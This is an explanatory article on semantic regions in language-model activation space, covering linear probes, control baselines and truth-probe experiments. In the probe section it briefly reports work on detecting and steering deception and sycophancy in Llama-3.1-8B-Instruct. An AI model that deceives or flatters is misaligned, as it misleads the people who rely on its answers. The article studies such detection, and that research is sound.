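# Semantic regions in language models' activation space and the evidence that they are real

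## Activation space and the tests a region must pass

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. It converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and transforms that list many times before making a prediction. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can save them. Two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, and three can mark a point in a room. In the same way, an activation with several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called activation space. Nobody can picture this space, but much of ordinary geometry still holds there.

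A semantic region is a part of activation space whose points share a meaning, such as the part where activations from true statements lie. The idea that meanings are regions is older than language models. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors described human concepts as regions of a space with dimensions and distances. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) count his work among the precedents for today's research on models, and note that no accepted theory describes how language models organise meaning. The candidates include straight directions, many-sided solids, circles and curved surfaces, and much of the disagreement comes from people testing one of these and reporting another.

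### From a sentence to a point

When a language model is given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", it first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full stop is also a token. The model then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table that has one for every token in its vocabulary. At this stage the vector for "Paris" is the same in every sentence, except that some older models add a position marker to it.

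The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps as follows, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

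$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Both blocks add to the vector $x^l$ that arrives at layer $l$ instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that at any depth it is the starting vector plus the output of every earlier layer. It has the same number of entries at every layer, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

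If every word is one token, the sentence has eight tokens, and a model with forty layers computes 320 residual-stream vectors for it. Most of these are poor candidates for representing the whole sentence, because attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens. The vector at "Paris" cannot depend on "France", so it cannot encode whether the sentence is true, but the vector at the full stop can. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used sentences of this form with LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta. They read the activation at the closing full stop in layer 15, which is a vector of 5,120 numbers. Doing the same for sentences about many cities, some naming the right country and some the wrong one, gives a cloud of points.

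### One drawing, several different claims

On a sheet of paper with two axes, each dot can stand for one activation. An arrow pointing right represents a direction, whatever its length. A vertical line through the middle of the sheet is a hyperplane, as is a flat surface in three dimensions. In general, a hyperplane consists of all points $h$ at which some weighted sum of the coordinates, $w \cdot h$, equals a fixed number. Everything on one side of it is a half-space.

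If the dots gather in two clumps with mostly empty paper between them, each clump is a cluster. A disc around one clump is convex because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A crescent is not convex, since the line between its tips passes outside it. If the dots lie along a ring, the ring is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number, the angle, gives a dot's position on it even though the paper has two dimensions.

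A stable region is a part of activation space within which moving an activation barely changes the model's output. It cannot be found from recorded activations alone. A researcher has to move an activation slightly, let the model finish its computation from the altered vector, and compare the output with the original. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report such regions, with abrupt changes in output at their borders. A region could meet this definition even if no real sentence produces an activation inside it.

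Neither a perfect classifier nor a clear difference between averages is evidence of clusters. Suppose the dots form a single round cloud that thins out from the middle, and every dot to the right of the central line comes from a true statement and every dot to the left from a false one. The line separates the two kinds of statement without error, and if the cloud is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of the two halves lie about 1.6 apart. Yet the cloud has no gap and no clusters, and the dots are densest along the line.

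Clusters can also be real but unrelated to the meaning being tested. When Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, they sometimes found that statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false. Properties that vary by degrees should produce a continuous spread of activations, without a gap. Examples include latitude, longitude and the release dates of books, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list among the properties that researchers have found along directions.

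### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have studied directions by far the most of all the shapes a region might take. This work began with word vectors, which small networks learned by predicting the words that appear near a given word. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) that the vector for "Madrid", minus the one for "Spain", plus the one for "France", is closer to the vector for "Paris" than to that of any other word. If this holds in general, adding roughly the same vector to any country's vector gives the vector for its capital. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) distinguishes this constant difference between pairs from clustering, the tendency of similar words, such as country names or composers' names, to have vectors near each other.

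The arithmetic was less dependable than it seemed from the famous examples. As Lee and colleagues recount, GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on tests of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger and more varied test.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form, in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is roughly any property the network picks out, and several can be present at once. If features 1 and 2 have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, with another term for each further feature. The vector at our full stop might then contain an amount of "about France", an amount of "about a city" and an amount of "true".

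They argue that a network would work like this partly because it is convenient. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can detect a feature stored along a direction in one step, where another arrangement would take several. A model could also store many more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference between them. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

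The name "linear representation hypothesis" spread quickly after that. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers using it by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Its meaning also became vague. The strong reading, that all features are directions, is false, because the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If the hypothesis says only that some features are directions, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim.

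A model trained on the moves of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. A linear classifier trained to recover the colour of each stone from the model's activations was only 62–75% accurate, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis that models represent features along straight directions. When researchers instead trained the classifier to recover whether each stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board along straight directions, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than colour alone.

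### Four tests

Since almost any cloud of points will yield some region if one looks long enough, a claimed region has to earn its label. Four demands do most of the work:

1. It predicts the meaning of examples that played no part in finding it.
2. It keeps predicting when the kind of text changes.
3. Altering the activation alters the model's output in the way the meaning implies.
4. The claim survives a change of coordinates that leaves the model's behaviour as it was.

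**Prediction.** A region must be tested on new examples because activation space has so many dimensions. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a hyperplane can split almost any set of up to 5,121 points into two labeled groups, even if the labels are assigned at random. A perfect fit to a thousand sentences is therefore not evidence that the region is real. Researchers fit a linear probe, a classifier whose boundary is a hyperplane, on some of the data and score it on the rest.

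Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful second check because it ignores the labels. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If true and false statements separate when the points are plotted along the top two directions, the separation isn't the result of training a classifier to find it. But PCA ranks directions by spread, and the directions with the most spread may not correspond to the property of interest. The "China" clumps appeared in plots like this. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets so that little besides truth varied, which gave truth a good chance of dominating the plot. A property that doesn't appear in the top two components may still lie along a direction with less spread.

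**Transfer.** True sentences about cities and countries tend to pair names that often appear together in print. A region that tracked only this association could separate true from false in new city sentences very well. It would fail on negated sentences, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still pairs two associated names. Testing the region on sentences about Spanish vocabulary or comparisons of numbers checks for other accidental cues. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the region may have tracked something narrower than truth, or the model may encode truth along different directions in different kinds of sentence.

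**Intervention.** A region can pass both of these tests and still play no part in what the model does. Zhang and colleagues stress that high probe accuracy shows only that someone can decode a property from the activations; the model's later computation may never use it. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and checking how the model's output changes.

Activation patching replaces a whole activation. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and left the model to supply the last label. They also saved the activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they repeated the Chicago run, but replaced the activation at one token and layer with the saved Toronto one and let the model compute the rest from there. They measured $\log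 P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ for each token and layer patched. If a patch raises this value a lot, the activation at that spot carries something the answer depends on, but it need not be truth. A patch replaces all 5,120 numbers at once, and at the city's own token the most likely difference between the two activations is which city they represent.

Steering is more selective. It adds a chosen vector to the activation,

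$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation of examples with the property minus the average of examples without it. In a well-known case that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text drifted towards the bridge. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model somehow, so a good steering experiment predicts the particular change in advance and compares it with pushes of equal length in random directions.

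**Change of coordinates.** The numbers in an activation depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and get a model that behaves identically. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) extends this to models with RMSNorm, a common rescaling step, which allow any rotation after a small adjustment to the weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of how the model is written down, not of the function it computes.

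Rotating activation space preserves distances and angles, and therefore clusters. Stretching the axes by different amounts keeps straight lines straight, so a hyperplane that divided the points still divides them and a convex region stays convex. But stretching changes angles and relative distances, along with anything that depends on them, such as the ranking of directions in PCA.

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two directions agree, is the easiest case to work through. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

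$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The arrows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. Stretch the horizontal axis threefold and they become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Someone who reads "unrelated" off the first drawing would read "nearly the same" off the second. Low values also come cheap in high dimensions: two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a near-zero value between two concepts is weak evidence that the model keeps them apart.

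Stretching simple word vectors changes only how they are described, because the weights that follow can undo it exactly, as Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022. Stretching a residual stream with RMSNorm generally changes more than the description, because the rescaling step depends on the vector's length. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* confirms that individual coordinates have special significance in trained models' residual streams, although the theory of rotations implies they should not. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

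## Linear probes and what their scores show

Researchers usually test whether a region predicts a meaning by training a linear probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method for image-recognition networks, training simple classifiers on each layer to see how much its activations revealed about the image. A high score, such as 97% accuracy, can come from a direction the model uses or from the wording of the test sentences, so it is easy to overinterpret.

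### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we have a list of sentences about cities, half of them true. We run each one through the model and save the activation $x_i$ at the closing full stop, at one chosen layer. True sentences get the label $y_i = 1$ and false ones $y_i = 0$. We set aside a random fifth of the sentences and use the rest to fit a linear probe, which consists of a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the activation, and an offset $b$. The probe classifies a sentence as true whenever $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero. Its accuracy is the share of sentences it classifies correctly among those we set aside or, in a transfer test, in a different dataset.

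Methods differ mainly in how they choose $w$. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability,

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, called an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. Without it, training on perfectly separable data never converges, because once the probe separates the data, scaling up $w$ and $b$ always lowers the sum. The direction of $w$ still converges, to the one whose hyperplane has the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1, then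 set $\lambda$ to 10.

The mass-mean probe needs no such search. It takes the average activation of the true sentences, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- .$$

After shifting the data so that its overall average is zero, the probe answers "true" when $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. Marks and Tegmark also use a corrected form, which replaces $\theta$ with

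$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \theta .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together after we subtract each class's average from its points. This probe has been known since 1936 as linear discriminant analysis. It is equivalent to stretching the space until the scatter within each class is equally wide in every direction, then using the difference between the class averages. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

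### An example in two dimensions

Suppose truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along $(1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature, such as whether the city is on the coast, moves it by +3 or −3 along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two vary independently, and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the activations form four equally large clumps.

| Sentence | Centre of clump | Mass-mean score, $x_1$ | Corrected score, about $x_1 - x_2$ |
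|---|---|---|---|
| True, coastal | (3.12, 2.12) | 3.12 | 1 |
| True, inland | (−1.12, −2.12) | −1.12 | 1 |
| False, coastal | (1.12, 2.12) | 1.12 | −1 |
| False, inland | (−3.12, −2.12) | −3.12 | −1 |

The true points average $(1, 0)$ and the false points $(-1, 0)$, so $\theta = (2, 0)$. This is exactly the truth direction, because the coastal feature cancels out in both averages. But the mass-mean probe is useless as a classifier here, because it labels the true inland points false and the false coastal points true, getting half the points wrong.

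For the corrected probe we need the covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4.54 & 4.50 \\ 4.50 & 4.54 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta \;\propto\; (4.54, -4.50) \approx (1, -1).$$

The coastal feature moves both coordinates by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The corrected probe misclassifies about one point in 5,000. Its direction is 45 degrees away from the direction in which truth moves the activations, and logistic regression would find nearly the same direction as the probe.

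So a good classifier's direction may differ from that of the feature it detects. This matters when a probe's direction is used for steering. Adding $(2, 0)$ to a false point moves it to the matching true clump, while a step along $(1, -1)$ just long enough to reverse the corrected probe's score ends in empty space between the clumps. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, mass-mean directions usually changed the model's answers more than logistic regression directions did. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference of averages was better at steering. The results were reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

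The example also shows why the choice of score matters. The mass-mean probe has an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a random true point scores higher than a random false one three times in four. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", and a cut-off that suits one dataset or method may not suit another. The covariance correction may not suit other datasets either, since $\Sigma$ describes the scatter of only one. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected probe only for held-out sentences from the training dataset, and the plain one for every other dataset.

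### Why separating the training data proves nothing

A counting theorem explains why a hyperplane can fit even random labels in thousands of dimensions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a hyperplane can divide $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. The count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the $2^N$ ways to label the points with two labels, a hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly

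$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one new point to $N$ old ones. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because shifting the hyperplane slightly puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(N, d-1)$ labellings of the old points extend in both ways. So $C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

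When $N$ is no larger than $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient of $N-1$. These add up to $2^{N-1}$, so $C(N, d) = 2^N$ and a hyperplane can separate *every* labelling. A dataset of 1,116 statements and a model with 4,096-dimensional activations are well inside this range. There are about $10^{336}$ ways to call those statements true or false, and a linear probe can fit all of them perfectly, including the ones we would get by flipping coins. Even with twice as many points as dimensions, half of all labellings are separable. (An offset $b$ counts as one more dimension. For the four corners of a square, a straight line can therefore produce 14 of the 16 labellings, all but the two that pair opposite corners.)

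Real activations behave much as the theorem predicts. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on training probes, reports hyperplanes that separate the training data without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. For a sarcasm dataset, such hyperplanes existed at all 28 layers, including the earliest.

Cover also asked what the training points imply about a new one. If there are no more training points than dimensions, some of the separating hyperplanes put the new point on one side and some on the other, whatever the labels, so perfect separation does not determine the new point's category. By Cover's formula, it would take about 45,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions before only one new point in ten remained ambiguous in this way. Yet probes trained on a thousand sentences often predict new ones well. They can do so because points of one category may bunch together and a training method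 may place the boundary in the middle of the gap between categories, neither of which Cover's analysis considered.

Only a probe's score on held-out data counts, because a probe would fit its training data even if the labels were random. On new sentences, that probe would be right about half the time. If a fifth of 1,116 statements are held out, the test set has 223, and guessing on that many gives a score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. A score of 90% is far outside that range, but 58% is barely outside it and is weaker evidence than it looks, especially if it is the best result from forty layers.

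### Control tasks and random networks

A probe can do well on new sentences because they share words with the sentences it was trained on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by learning which label goes with each word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

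A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the more flexible one could have achieved this almost entirely by memorisation. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

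*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solver just memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising takes many bits even when it produces high accuracy.

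The finding about flexible probes has held up better than the details of the task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) repeated the comparison on modern language models. For English, selectivity was usually the same or lower with a more flexible probe than with a linear one, though for Turkish it was sometimes higher.

Random labels are a poor control for true and false sentences if every sentence appears only once, because a probe can't memorise anything that helps on held-out sentences, so any probe will score about 50%. A more useful control attaches the random labels to something that recurs, such as the country. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning models, does this with position. It trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations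 from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another baseline keeps the labels but replaces the trained model with a network of the same architecture whose weights are still at their random starting values. The same probe is then trained on that network's activations. These probes can score surprisingly well, since a random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) proves that a single random layer, if wide enough, can make two classes separable by a hyperplane. If a probe scores 85% on the trained model and 80% on the random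 one, at most a small part of its success depends on what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang mention earlier work in which the difference between trained and random networks was clearer when the probe had fewer training examples.

None of these baselines rules out a cue that correlates with the real labels. High selectivity therefore does not prove that the activations encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets it that way. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out data. The activations formed three clean clusters, and the result would have passed the usual tests with shuffled labels ($p < 0.0002$). But the three kinds of problem also had different formats, and format accounted for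 the whole separation. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the format and the reasoning, so these tests cannot show which one the probes detected.

### Floors and ceilings

To find such cues, we can try to predict the labels from the text without using the model at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this the basis of a general scale for probe scores. Let $T$ be the property the probe predicts, $I$ the full input to the model, and $O$ a simple description of that input, such as the fragments of words it contains. The *floor* is the best score possible from $O$ alone, and the *ceiling* is the best score possible from $I$. Both are values of $R^2$, the share of the variation in $T$ that a prediction accounts for. For any information $A$, the best possible value is

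$$\rho_A^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance of } T \text{ once } A \text{ is known}}{\text{variance of } T},$$

so the floor is $\rho_O^2$ and the ceiling is $\rho_I^2$. The distance between them is the *headroom*, $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. If a probe on the model's activations reaches $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

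A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and 1 means it recovers everything the input supports. For properties with separate categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of $R^2$.

Garg first tried the scale on small transformers where both limits can be computed exactly. The transformers had to combine the results of several imaginary scientific studies, and the probe predicted how precise the studies were as a group. When the studies became noisier, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after, so its $R^2$ fell because the new data contained less information about the answer, not because the model's representation had got worse.

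Headroom can also shrink when a simple baseline already predicts well. In scGPT, a model of gene activity, probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, yet recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. On the first dataset, a simple technical measurement already predicted most of the answer.

Garg then audited four well-known claims about what transformers represent. To set the floors, Garg trained several standard classifiers and regression methods on the same examples as the probes, but gave them only letter fragments, words or, for Othello, simple summaries of the moves. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the other three claims, Garg could not estimate a ceiling and set it to 1, which can only understate a positive share. The shares are approximate, because stronger text-only methods might raise the floors. Where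 the table gives two figures, they are for a smaller and a larger Llama-2 model.

| Claim tested | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide ($R^2$) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Location of US places ($R^2$) | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Location within New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello board as black and white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
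| Othello board as mine and theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% / 94% |
| Truth, from city statements to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 92% / 98% |
| Age, gender, education and status of users | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | too little headroom |

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama-2's activations at the end of a place name predict the place's coordinates. Spelling alone also predicts location well, partly because some names contain a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still did much better than spelling for the world and the United States, so the claim holds at that scale. It does not hold for New York City, where borough names and numbers in the text predict location about as well as the larger model's activations. Their probes for dates recovered at least 75% of the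 headroom for songs, films and books, but only 21% and 54% for news headlines.

In Othello, a player places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc and how long ago, but does not compute the flips. It predicts the black-and-white board with 80% accuracy, which is higher than a linear probe achieves from the activations. A nonlinear probe reaches 89%, but this is only 45% of the headroom between the floor and perfect accuracy. When the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead, the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom. The model must therefore have computed the flips, and the claim that it tracks the board holds with these labels.

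**Truth.** For most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, wording alone predicts truth little better than guessing. Comparisons of numbers are the exception. A statement that starts with a large number, such as "Ninety-seven is larger than fifty-two", is likely to be true, and wording alone scores 0.99 on these comparisons. A probe trained and tested on them therefore shows very little. Transfer is much better evidence, because wording learned from one dataset rarely helps on another. A text-only classifier trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while the activation probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. In these tests, a truth direction does carry over to new kinds of statement.

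This doesn't hold for every pair of datasets. After training on "larger than" sentences, the text-only classifier got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, because the same cue now indicated the opposite label. The probe on Llama-2-13B did almost as badly, with 7% accuracy, and the one on the 70B model reached only 55%. Garg gives no share of headroom for cases like this because a floor below chance isn't meaningful.

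**User demographics.** Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. Their data were conversations in which language models played users with given attributes. An audit found that a simple word-based classifier did as well as the probes, even when it had only the user's side of the conversation. The classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text, since its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama-2-Chat. The probes' scores cannot settle whether Llama-2-Chat represents its user, because the wording of the conversations already reveals the attributes.

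Garg's floors test only the cues in the simple description. Letter and word counts cannot capture which names often appear together in print, because learning this takes far more text than the probe's training set contains. A truth probe could therefore score above the floor by measuring this association instead of truth. Association is unlikely to explain the transfer to negated translations, because the training data included city statements with "not", which are usually false when the names in them often appear together.

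### Information the model does not use

A score far above the baseline doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a network kept a perfect copy of its input, a flexible enough probe could learn almost any task from it. A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. This test can be too narrow. Lee and colleagues report that a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

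A residual stream probably contains unused information, because what an early layer adds can stay readable long after the last layer that uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a pattern in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe that distinguished text from images was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but interventions along the corresponding axis had their largest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, the probe worked only at some layers, and moving activations along a single axis had no effect.

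*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests the same gap on a published truth probe. It breaks the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Removing the parts most closely aligned with the probe seldom changed the model's true-or-false answers. Removing parts chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed the answers 17.6% of the time, almost three times as often.

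## The Geometry of Truth experiments

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a language model has one representation of truth that covers many kinds of statement. They first presented their experiments at a workshop in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. Other researchers had already built two kinds of truth probe. Both scored well on some data, but critics had shown that they could fail on other data where a real truth detector should succeed.

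### Earlier truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from the idea that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for instance, a writer is more likely to call this an old misconception. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Then they trained a small neural network on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The network had three hidden layers, so its boundary between true and false could be curved.

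Average accuracy at the best of five layers was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. The LLaMA-2-7B scores ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell also showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether each statement was true. It was right only 54% of the time.

They also showed that the classifier was not just measuring a sentence's probability. A model calculates that probability by multiplying its probabilities for each successive token, so longer sentences and rarer words lower it. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". The classifier, which scores sentences from 0 (false) to 1 (true), gave the first 0.03 and the second 0.62.

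However, Azaria and Mitchell had trained the classifier only on affirmative statements. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it fails on statements containing "not", so it had probably learned something closer to word associations than to truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in language models' activations without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation must be true, but not both.

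The method starts from a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and save the model's activation for each. The two texts differ in two obvious ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference from the activations, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations.

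They then train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the second is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.05. Outputting 0.5 for both gives a total of 0.25, and outputting 0 for both gives 1. To answer a new question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which here gives 0.85 in favour of "Yes".

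This formula does not distinguish true from false. A probe that swapped the two labels would score just as well, because a consistent pair of probabilities stays consistent when swapped. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate on the test set.

Across five models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with the true labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, which suggests that it had found something that was not specific to that task.

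In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still represents the right answer when it gives the wrong one, although they noticed that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the fall.

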